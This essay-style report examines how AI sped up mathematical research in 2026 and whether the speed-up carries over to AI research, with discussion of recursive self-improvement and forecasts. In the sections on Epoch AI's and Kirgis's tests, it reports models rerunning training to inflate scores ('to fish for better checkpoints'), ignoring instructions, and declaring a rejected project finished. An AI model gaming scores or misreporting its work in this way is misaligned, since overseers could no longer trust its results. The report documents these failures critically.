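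Other trials suggest that older models often lacked the ability. By January 2026 many people had tried public models on Erdős problems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* cites a database of these attempts, kept by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, with a success rate of 1 to 2 per cent. Nearly all the failures happened after somebody had adopted the tool, so slow adoption does not explain them. Better prompting might have solved some of these problems, but probably not most.

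Henry Yuen's question about quantum games comes close to a controlled comparison. GPT-5.5 made little progress on it, even with Yuen prompting. About a month later, Claude Fable needed only a generic prompt, so the difference almost certainly came from the model.

### Why the largest results did not wait for adoption

OpenAI and Anthropic obtained most of the famous autumn results with models that outsiders could not use. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem eight days after the company began training their model. Internal models also produced the October release, the faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths, and the solution of the invariant subspace problem. Slow adoption by mathematicians outside the companies could not have delayed these results.

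Users did not always need to be experts either. Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, did little more than encourage Claude before it improved the known share of zeta zeros on the critical line. When a model can work from such simple instructions, its users have less to learn, which shortens the adoption lag.

Developers can be slow to use their own models, though. OpenAI set its agents to work on the Millennium problems only after hearing rumours that someone else had solved two of them. Its earlier models might have done more if the company had tried them on more problems. But OpenAI had its gold-level model in July 2025 and strong commercial reasons to announce a famous theorem, and it did not publish the unit distance result until ten months later. The simplest explanation is that its models could not yet produce such a result, which agrees with Etingof and Gerovitch, who date the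 ability to do mathematical research to 2026.

Lags therefore explain much more of the wait for modest results than for famous ones. Ryu's proof came three months after the gold-level scores, and he could have used GPT-5 for two of those months. For the unit distance conjecture, release and adoption by outsiders added no delay, because OpenAI ran its own model. The only lag was the time the company took to try the problem, check the proof and prepare it for publication. If this took six months, as the AlphaEvolve paper did, the ability existed by November 2025 and lags account for over half of the ten-month delay. If it took a few weeks, which is more likely given how quickly OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result, they account for about a tenth. For the Navier–Stokes result, lags account for only days of the fourteen months.

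## How much mathematics has sped up

Speeding up mathematics can mean writing more papers, solving more known open problems, or understanding the subject faster. By December 2026, AI had changed these by very different amounts.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers written | New manuscripts, whatever they contain | Whether a result matters, and work released outside the usual channels |
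| Listed problems solved | Answers to questions that people wrote down in advance | New theories and questions, and problems too obscure for any list |
| Understanding gained | What mathematicians can explain, connect and use | Results that are certain but that nobody can follow; it also has no agreed unit |

### The record up to August 2026

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* dates from 14 August 2026, before any of the autumn's results. The largest change it found in mathematics was in the number of papers. Mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics papers to arXiv in July, up from 377 in January and a monthly average of 368 in 2025.

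METR does not treat submissions as a measure of discoveries, and it is unclear how much of the mathematics in the extra papers came from AI. If AI had done substantial work in all of them, about half of July's papers would have had such help, but Jin and colleagues found that only 12 per cent of combinatorics papers from March to August disclosed it. Either many authors didn't mention it, or AI mostly helped them write up their own results faster.

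Since then, the paper count has left out some of the most important work. OpenAI put its October manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code. Counting papers can also overstate how much was done, since OpenAI wrote 722 manuscripts about 372 problems.

METR counted solved problems on lists that mathematicians had drawn up for their own purposes, including David Hilbert's of 1900, Stephen Smale's of 1998, the Millennium Prize problems and Ben Green's 100 problems. By August, AI had helped with three entries: the Jacobian conjecture from Smale's list, Green's Problem 44 and half of Green's Problem 100. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration. AI had solved none of the 78 problems on a computational geometry list, and people had solved 13 of the 17 resolved ones by 2010.

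METR counted two full solutions and the half solution on Green's list between its December 2025 revision and mid-August. The old rate of just under two a year would have given slightly more than one. The recent pace is therefore roughly twice the earlier one, but the numbers are so small that one more or one fewer solution would change this estimate a lot.

The Erdős problems are more numerous, but their solutions are hard to date. Thomas Bloom warns that his website records when he changed a problem's status, which may be decades after somebody solved it. METR instead dated each solution by the year of the paper that Bloom cites. By this measure, the solution rate rose in 2024, which METR could not explain, and rose further in 2026, when many of the solutions came from AI. The earlier rise is a reason for caution, because the rate can evidently jump without an obvious cause.

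Progress on one problem, multiplying large tables of numbers, did not speed up. The school method for multiplying two *n* × *n* tables takes about n³ operations, and better methods take about n^ω for a smaller exponent ω. Mathematicians lowered the best proved value of ω from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but the six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024. For tables with a million rows, ignoring constant factors, the gains from 1969 to 1990 reduced the work about 390-fold and the recent ones reduced it by 3 per cent. People found all these improvements. AI had found better methods for tables of particular sizes, as AlphaEvolve did in 2025, but none that lowered the exponent.

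METR used lists of open problems to conclude that mathematics had accelerated "somewhat". The same lists would have given a stronger result by December, because AI settled two of the listed problems within five days in November. One was the Riemann hypothesis, which is on Hilbert's, Smale's and the Millennium list, and the other was the linear programming question that OpenAI answered, which is on Smale's. METR had counted only five problems on Smale's list as resolved since 1998, including the Jacobian conjecture.

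### The most-discussed problems

On 2 December, djbinder reported that 32 of the 100 open problems discussed most in papers had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four.

The ranking depends on how often papers mention each problem, so nobody has to judge how important a problem is. It also gives some weight to usefulness, because a conjecture that many theorems assume will appear in many papers. But it favours problems that are old, have a fixed name and belong to large fields. A question that specialists describe in different ways may get few mentions even if it is central to their work.

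Related problems can also inflate a count. One argument proved both the Riemann hypothesis and a generalized version of it, which could be counted as one result or two. It can also be difficult to judge whether a problem is solved. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, allows an outside force. Quanta Magazine reported in November that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had announced a solution without an outside force.

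ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks 1,273 candidate problems by importance. Language models compare the problems in pairs, considering factors such as a problem's place in its field, its reach into other fields and its fame. A statistical model combines these comparisons into the ranking. Comparisons by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models get a weight of 1, while those by the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek get 0.95 and 0.90. ProofAtlas describes these weights as choices, not measurements of accuracy, and notes that the order of neighbouring problems can be uncertain.

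According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release included apparent proofs for 90 of these 500 problems, or 18 per cent. Because this list was compiled without counting mentions, that share makes it unlikely that djbinder's result is just a product of the ranking method, although both lists favour famous problems.

### A rough speed-up factor

The count gives a speed-up factor if we use the same 100 problems for both periods and count each solution equally. The 32 problems solved in the recent half-year exceed the total for 1992 to 2025, so that total was at most 31 in 34 years, or at most 0.91 a year. The recent pace is 64 a year if the half-year is typical, or 32 a year if none were solved in the other half.

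| Recent pace | Compared with the 1992–2025 average | Compared with the best earlier year |
|---|---|---|
| 64 a year | At least 70 times | 16 times |
| 32 a year | At least 35 times | 8 times |

The average is the better baseline, because the best of the 34 years was partly luck. Doubling the half-year's count to get an annual rate probably exaggerates the speedup, since people began counting after an unusual number of results had appeared. A factor of about 35 is therefore a reasonable estimate, though it could be as low as 8 on cautious assumptions or as high as 70 on generous ones.

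This factor applies to famous problems, which AI companies have a strong reason to choose because solving one brings publicity. OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems to get its October results. Some of the increase therefore comes from a much larger effort aimed at the kind of problem djbinder counted. The factor also measures how many solutions appeared, not how quickly a single piece of work is finished. It is consistent with Pixton's estimate of at most a 15 per cent gain in his own research, since a company can run thousands of attempts at once while a mathematician still spends days understanding one answer.

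### Whether the pace can last

The pace can't last long on this list. At most 68 of the 100 problems remain, and at 64 a year they would run out in about 13 months. The pace could fall much sooner if the remaining problems are too hard for current systems.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe this with a tree that people and a robot are picking. The robot is fast and cheap but can reach only the lower branches. They developed the model for research on AI itself, though they also apply the idea to Erdős problems. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

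λ · e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) · e^(−h)

where *h* and *a* stand for human and robot effort, each multiplied by how quickly that effort finds apples. More robot effort shrinks only the first term. Running the robot twice as long therefore does not produce twice as many apples, and eventually only people make progress.

A count of solutions over one period can't show how large λ is. Suppose AI solves 32 of 100 open problems in the first half-year, then solves the same fraction of the reachable ones in each later half-year, and people solve none.

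| Problems within reach | First half-year | Second half-year | Third half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 6 | 1 |
| 70 | 32 | 17 | 9 |
| 100 | 32 | 22 | 15 |

The first half-year is the same in all three cases. After a year, the speed-up is nearly over if only 40 problems are within reach, but it slows much more gradually if all of them are.

Better models raise λ, so each new generation can produce another burst of solutions. Cunningham and Shetty quote Terence Tao, who compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres in a mountain range. When he spoke, AI had helped solve about fifty Erdős problems and some six hundred remained. The tools had reached the tops of the lowest walls, and he thought the next big advance in the models might let them clear "a few more". The unit distance disproof, the October release and the Riemann hypothesis all came after Cunningham and Shetty published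 their model in April, so AI models' reach has so far grown faster than the accessible problems have run out.

Their basic model also leaves out the way one solution can bring other problems within reach, an effect that may be large in mathematics. Alpöge and Claude started their work on the Riemann hypothesis from one of OpenAI's October results. If this happens often, solving problems replenishes the supply of easier ones.

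Measuring progress also depends on a supply of good open problems. In Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton calls these problems a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and says they provide long-term goals and a yardstick for progress. djbinder makes a related comparison with Go, whose professional players can keep competing with each other however strong the machines become, while a theorem stays proved. Mathematicians can pose new problems, but these have no history of failed attempts to show how hard they are. Lists like djbinder's will therefore become worse measures of progress as AI solves more of their entries.

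Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician whom METR quotes as an extreme case, predicted in August that AI would solve 99 per cent of current questions by the end of the year. He expected at least a million proved conjectures, starting from about 1,000 a month, which would have required the monthly number to grow more than fivefold every month through December. In early December, at least a third of the 100 most-discussed problems were still open. His prediction that people would understand few of the new proofs looks much more accurate.

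### Theorems and understanding

In 1994 the geometer William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* that proving theorems is the wrong measure of progress. He asked how mathematicians advance human understanding, and denied that they were trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought their proof was controversial because people wanted one they could understand, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) notes that some people are still looking for such a proof.

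*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* applies the same argument to AI by imagining that a machine had produced a valid but obscure proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover everything that made Andrew Wiles's proof important. The argument is convincing for Fermat's Last Theorem, which has few uses of its own, but less so for the Riemann hypothesis. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis, and a valid proof of it would establish those theorems even if nobody understood the proof.

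*Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people often quote Thurston's essay without its context. Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticized speculative mathematics. They had used his work as an example, calling it "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints". In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they objected that understanding comes on many levels and that Thurston was describing the level a teacher might want for students. They wrote that a mathematician of his extraordinary power might manage with informal explanations, but that he should be careful about assuming others could.

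AI has made part of Jaffe and Quinn's disagreement with Thurston less pressing. Jaffe and Quinn worried about claims without reliable proofs, and Lean can now check proofs reliably. The understanding that Thurston cared about is still scarce.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) discusses Theorem 0.5, which he considers the second-best result of his career as a mathematician. Its proof takes only a few pages once the preliminaries are in place, and finding the exact statement was also easy. The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and inventing definitions that made it easy to express. Other mathematicians later used these definitions in a 700-page book, but Bessis got his reputation from a different paper, which used one of them to prove a well-known conjecture.

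Bessis concludes that mathematicians reward the wrong achievement. He jokes that under their unwritten rules, definitions are worth zero points and explaining things earns negative points. A machine that proves theorems could therefore destroy the system of rewards while barely affecting the main intellectual work. His subtitle, "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it", refers to this possibility.

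His example also supports the people who count theorems. Anyone can invent a definition, and one of the best signs that this one was worth having is that it helped settle an old conjecture. If AI settles the old conjectures first, mathematicians lose a way of telling which new ideas are good. Bessis wrote in April, before OpenAI's October release, in which Xie found several proof techniques with no known precedent. Those techniques are not the kind of new language Bessis has in mind, though.

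Aaronson is more optimistic about the theorems. He predicts that the ideas in OpenAI's October papers will have uses, some of them practical, once mathematicians understand them. He takes this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are content to let AI do the understanding and applying as well. His prediction is compatible with Thurston's argument, since in both much of the benefit comes after somebody has understood the proof. The two differ mainly in how much value they give a proof before then.

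### Simplifying and reading AI proofs

People have already simplified some of the proofs, including the unit distance disproof and the one about 3SUM and shortest paths. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to simplify. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted by Quanta Magazine, said that it "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years". Alpöge expected others to simplify it greatly, probably right away. The 76,000-line version of the Lean code followed within days and is much easier to check, but even a short Lean proof can be very hard for a person to follow.

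The Unique Games proof may need a new argument rather than a shorter version of the old one. Such proofs depend on a code, a way of writing down information so that a few spot checks reveal errors. The model invented a recursive code unlike those that specialists had used. Dana Moshkovitz told Aaronson that there might still be a proof with a more natural code. She found the paper's central claims scattered across many pages, but GPT-6 Astra assembled them when she asked. So AI can also make reading faster, though Moshkovitz still had to know what to ask for.

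Wilton listed three October results that he cares about and said there were at least ten others. He expected the proofs, which varied wildly in writing quality, to take months to check and digest. This is plausible for long papers. OpenAI's proof of the weak form of the Riemann hypothesis is 199 pages long, so a specialist who checked five pages every working day from 6 October would finish at the end of November, ten days after Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis.

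At two weeks per result, reading all 372 would take one person about 15 years, which is little work for a profession of many thousands if they share it. But often only a handful of specialists can read a given proof properly, and a few of them may have a dozen to read. They read proofs much more slowly than proofs can now be produced or checked. Their backlog will keep growing if new proofs arrive faster than they can read them.

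This has not stopped AI systems from building on each other's results. Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the October release cite the weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. So if progress means the number of correct theorems, how fast people can read no longer limits it, provided that Lean or another reliable check catches the errors.

If progress means human understanding, theorems that machines derive from other machines' theorems add nothing until somebody reads them. But a reader doesn't have to study every intermediate step. Mathematicians have always used theorems whose proofs they never read, and they may get most of the benefit from a few good explanations of the main ideas. AI could write those explanations too, although Claude's attempts to explain the Riemann proof in prose were far too long to publish.

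## Whether the speed-up carries over to AI research and other sciences

If faster thinking did this much for mathematics, it might do as much for other fields. AI research matters most here, because better AI systems could help to build still better ones, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. The inference from mathematics has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Mathematics needs very little besides thought.
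2. AI has sped up mathematics greatly.
3. AI research resembles mathematics in the features that made this possible.
4. So faster, cheaper or better thinking could greatly speed up AI research too.

Even in mathematics, which needs little besides thought, machines need chips to think, and OpenAI used roughly $15 million worth of computing in the effort that solved Navier–Stokes. Mathematical research requires chips for hardly anything else, but an AI company also needs them for experiments. The more AI researchers it runs, the fewer chips it has left to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats computing for thinking and computing for experiments as separate inputs, either of which can run short.

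AI raised the rate at which famous mathematical problems were solved perhaps 35-fold, but human understanding grew much more slowly. The count of solutions is probably the better guide for AI research, because a company can use whichever improvements its systems happen to find, including training methods that nobody yet understands. However, unlike a theorem, which stays proved, a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a larger one.

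Most of the disagreement is about whether AI research is similar enough to mathematics for the speed-up to carry over. Both happen on computers, and both give a system some way to test its ideas. But a training run is slower and more expensive than checking a proof in Lean, and its result is less conclusive.

### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by Epoch AI. Epoch AI had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each invent a technique for improving a language model after its basic training on text. Each system had 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one AI chip for 125 days. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

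On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods, but its method made training much slower. Comparing scores after similar training times, and excluding gains that came only from repeated runs, reduced the figure to 15 per cent. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2 per cent, too little to count as an improvement.

Both systems had rerun nearly identical training runs, although they had noted in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Results vary by chance, so the best of several runs looks good even if the method does nothing. If the standard deviation is one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Rerunning doesn't help in Lean, which rejects a false proof however many times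 it is submitted.

Newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, but they also fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 started to build it but gave up after several bad experiments. So having the idea was only part of the difficulty.

Models of the same generation had done far better in mathematics, where Fable 5 found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and mathematicians credited versions of GPT-5.6 with help on 20 old problems.

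But this comparison is unfair to the models, because the mathematical successes came from many attempts and Epoch AI tested only one problem. If each model had a 5.9 per cent chance of success, the rate in the October release, both would fail 89 per cent of the time. At the 50 per cent rate of First Proof, where every question had a known short answer, both would fail a quarter of the time. We therefore can't infer much from two failures about how often such systems would succeed. The inflated results are a clearer problem, since people would have to check everything the systems reported.

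Both companies have since released stronger models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of those two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Models may also be more skilled at mathematics than at other work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but 164 on its software engineering index, three points behind Fable 5.1.

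### Open-ended projects

Epoch AI's test had a score to raise, but much AI research starts with only a question. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. An agent gets the central question of a strong unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade what it produces. Kirgis and colleagues ran two of these evaluations, on papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

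The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how often to ask for a review. According to R&D World, one declared its project finished seven hours early, just after its own automatic reviewer had rejected it again. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole $3,000 in little more than two days and could not use the remaining 100 hours or so.

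Better software around the models might have helped, as it had on olympiad problems in 2025. Before the experiment, two thirds of the coauthors surveyed thought this software could explain a failure. But when the team repeated one experiment with OpenAI's Codex and a stronger version of Sol, nearly all the same faults appeared.

Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate. Still, how the agents failed is informative, because Claude also made no progress on the zeta function until a person told it to keep going. In mathematics, persistence mainly requires more thinking, but in AI research each new approach may also require new experiments.

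### Software flaws and optimization records

METR also looked for a speed-up outside mathematics. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* it found the sharpest rise in discoveries of security flaws, which are mistakes in software that an attacker could use. The last column of the table converts METR's counts to a yearly pace.

| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 |
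|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

AI found many of the extra flaws in cURL and OpenSSL, but in the public records it accounts for only a small share of the rise at Firefox and Microsoft. Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones, and the number that attackers exploited grew much more slowly.

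METR found no comparable change in seven records of optimization, where people try to make a program or method more efficient. Two of them are close to AI research. In the nanoGPT contest, people compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Training time fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the five contributions credited to AI made up a fairly small share of this. The other contest is to train an image-recognition program quickly. An AI system cut the best time, 2.59 seconds, by about 23 per cent, but earlier human improvements had been just as large.

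This is a puzzle, since a computer can test an optimization about as easily as a security flaw. METR suggests four possible reasons:

- People may have spent much more on AI searches for flaws. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them.
- Optimization may be harder for language models.
- Companies may keep their improvements secret.
- The records may be too poor to show a speed-up.

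Secrecy is a plausible explanation for AI training. Anthropic limited how much Fable 5 would help outsiders to develop frontier language models. But secrecy can hardly explain the steady pace of improvement in Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Only one change to Stockfish is credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6 per cent faster. Nobody had a strong commercial reason to hide improvements to a free chess program, or to spend much on finding them, so low spending is a better explanation than secrecy for Stockfish. METR's data also end in August, before the strongest models of the year came out.

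### How much waiting limits AI research

Companies have disclosed some improvements to their own systems. AlphaEvolve made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, and total training time fell by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the calculation took up only about a twentieth of the training time, which limited the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes.

The same law applies to a researcher who waits for experiments. If waiting takes up 10 per cent of a project's time and thinking becomes 100 times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.9/100), or about 9.2. If waiting takes up 60 per cent, the factor is 1/(0.6 + 0.4/100), or about 1.7, and even faster thinking can't raise it much further. Both shares are assumptions, and the true share probably varies a great deal between projects.

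Better thinking can also replace some of the experiments, as it can replace some computation in mathematics. A good researcher might test an idea on a small model first, stop a hopeless run early or skip an experiment because its result is predictable. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a more flexible formula:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*R* is research output, *L* is labour, including work by AI, and *E* is computing power for experiments. The number ρ determines how easily one can replace the other, usually expressed as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is below 1, labour and computing are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other. When it is above 1, they are substitutes. Take *L* and *E* as 1 at the start, increase labour a hundredfold and leave computing unchanged:

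| σ | Research speeds up by | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 30 | None |

With σ = 0.5, this is Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking and half waiting. Nobody knows the value of σ, and a small change in it changes the result enormously.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether labour can substitute for computing in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour and computing were substitutes. When they accounted for the growing size of the leading models, the two were complements, probably because a company that has to test ideas on models near the frontier gets fewer experiments out of the same chips as those models grow. The answer therefore depends on how well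 small experiments predict what happens in large models.

Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, addresses the same question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It calls the need for experiments one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could improve its own software at an accelerating pace. But Forethought has defended that idea against a similar objection about training data, arguing that software progress means getting the same abilities from less computing and less data, so a shortage of data need not stop that progress.

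Researchers at Epoch AI have also used the economists' formula, but it is hard to read a firm ceiling off it because the ceiling depends on the mix of labour and chips one starts from. For a company with today's chips and a single slow researcher, the formula with σ = 0.5 and equal weights implies that an unlimited number of brilliant colleagues could only double that person's output, which is absurd. The true ceiling is higher than the table suggests if today's companies also have too few researchers for their chips, and lower if they have too many.

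The dispute is also about diminishing returns. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates of *r*, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and *r* is above 1, each round of improvements adds more research labour than the next round needs, and progress accelerates. The central estimates, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill, lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. These values favour acceleration, but the review describes the data as limited and the evidence on computing as mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiments out of its model, so it can show only when AI thinking could replace human thinking.

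### Anthropic's speed-up

Evidence from inside a company could help settle these arguments, and the best available is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models.

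METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

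Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the main conclusions that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which is the evidence needed to resolve the dispute over computing.

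A doubling of overall progress may require a much larger gain in labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the steps:

1. A model's abilities depend on its software and on how much computing power goes into training it. If training compute grows at its old rate, software has to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Software research itself needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, output grows with the square root of labour, so a gain of two to three times takes four to nine times as much labour.
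3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which might raise the requirement to about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models. This is close to Cotra's figure, but people are often poor judges of how much a tool helps them.

The same numbers also fit Amdahl's law. Under that law, if labour is ten times faster and software progress two to three times faster, waiting took up 26 to 44 per cent of the original time. Even infinitely fast thinking could then make software research at most about 2.3 to 3.9 times faster. Under Cotra's assumption, a hundredfold gain in labour would instead make it ten times faster. So the current speed-up alone cannot show whether AI research is close to a ceiling.

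Anthropic's speed-up is compatible with the failures in Epoch AI's and Kirgis's tests. The agents in those tests worked alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers can pick the ideas and leave the rest to models, including some that nobody outside the company can use. Alpöge and Claude divided the work on the Riemann hypothesis in a similar way.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomized trial of people working with AI. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training a language model run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because both groups used AI, the trial measures the gain from using a better model, not the gain over working without AI. It also covers only one task, which had a clear score, and tasks of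 that kind suit AI best.

### The forecasts of November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project calculate from METR's estimate that AI itself makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. If 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 in METR's main estimate comes from AI, the result is about 1.7. That is five months ahead of the group's scenario, *AI 2027*.

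All the forecasters in the update now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as a company preferring to have only AI researchers over having the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

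They used several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgement about research | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the methods rely on information from one company over a short period, and extending a trend assumes that nothing will interrupt it. The earliest date also comes from a model in which a speed-up of 1.7 by November had a less than 4 per cent chance, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive assumptions. When something that unlikely happens, the model may be wrong, and then its surviving runs are not a reliable guide either. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake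 but reached no firm conclusion. They also say that they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that these would change the overall picture.

Still, the forecasts deserve more weight than an argument from mathematics alone, because they start from a measured speed-up in AI research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, and Cotra thinks it already has. OpenAI had judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) that the model did not reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

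### Millennium problems as a warning sign

Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, gives a different reason for a large update. He recalls that twenty years ago, sceptics said dangerous AI would not appear without warning. They said people would first see AI agents escape their restrictions and solve major mathematical problems, perhaps even Millennium problems, and that would be the time to panic. He says his most conservative colleagues in computer science would have agreed. Writing in September 2026, a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, he thinks that people who accepted these warning signs twenty years ago have no right to dismiss them now.

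Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, quotes Yudkowsky's description of the Riemann hypothesis as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". But Williams also considers the possibility that the ability to prove it doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, in which case AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

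Aaronson's argument is a good defence against moving the goalposts. How far solved Millennium problems should change someone's mind depends on how much more likely they are if AI is about to automate research than if it isn't. Suppose someone put the chance that AI is about to automate research at 20 per cent, and thought this would make solved Millennium problems three times as likely. Seeing them solved would raise the odds from 1:4 to 3:4, and the chance to 43 per cent. Someone who thought mathematics was just an unusually good subject for machines would consider the solutions nearly as likely either way and hardly change their estimate.

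The sceptics of 2006 probably did not think of mathematics as a special case, because no system then was brilliant at proofs but unreliable at ordinary office tasks. It is reasonable to use the later arrival of such systems as evidence, as long as one also counts evidence on the other side, such as the speed-up at Anthropic.

### Physics and the laboratory sciences

The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) doubts that AI's success in mathematics means it will soon "solve physics" or cure cancer. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, he argues that machines were always likely to master mathematics because, like chess, it follows formal rules. Other sciences depend on experiments. Even Einstein's theories relied on people who spent years building awkward devices from metal, glass and wire and getting them to produce reasonable data. AI can help design a new experiment, but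 the result is unknown until the experiment is run.

Frank also points out that scientists usually have to observe something before they can explain it. Nobody could derive the existence of mountains, living things or societies from a set of axioms. He thinks current AI is bad at the kind of understanding that comes from living in the world.

The comparison with chess makes the mathematics sound too easy. Formal rules can show whether a proof is valid, but they don't show where to look for one, and mathematicians had formal rules for many decades before machines could prove famous conjectures. His point about experiments is much stronger, as the Navier–Stokes proof illustrates. OpenAI's agents showed what certain equations allow without looking at any fluid, but experiments are needed to find out whether a real fluid, which consists of molecules, behaves like the equations under such extreme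 conditions.

If experiments take up 90 per cent of a project's time, thinking a hundred times faster speeds the project up by only about 11 per cent. Better thinking could also reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing them well. If it halved that number, the project would go about 2.2 times as fast. That would be valuable in medicine, but it is far smaller than the increase in solutions to famous mathematical problems.

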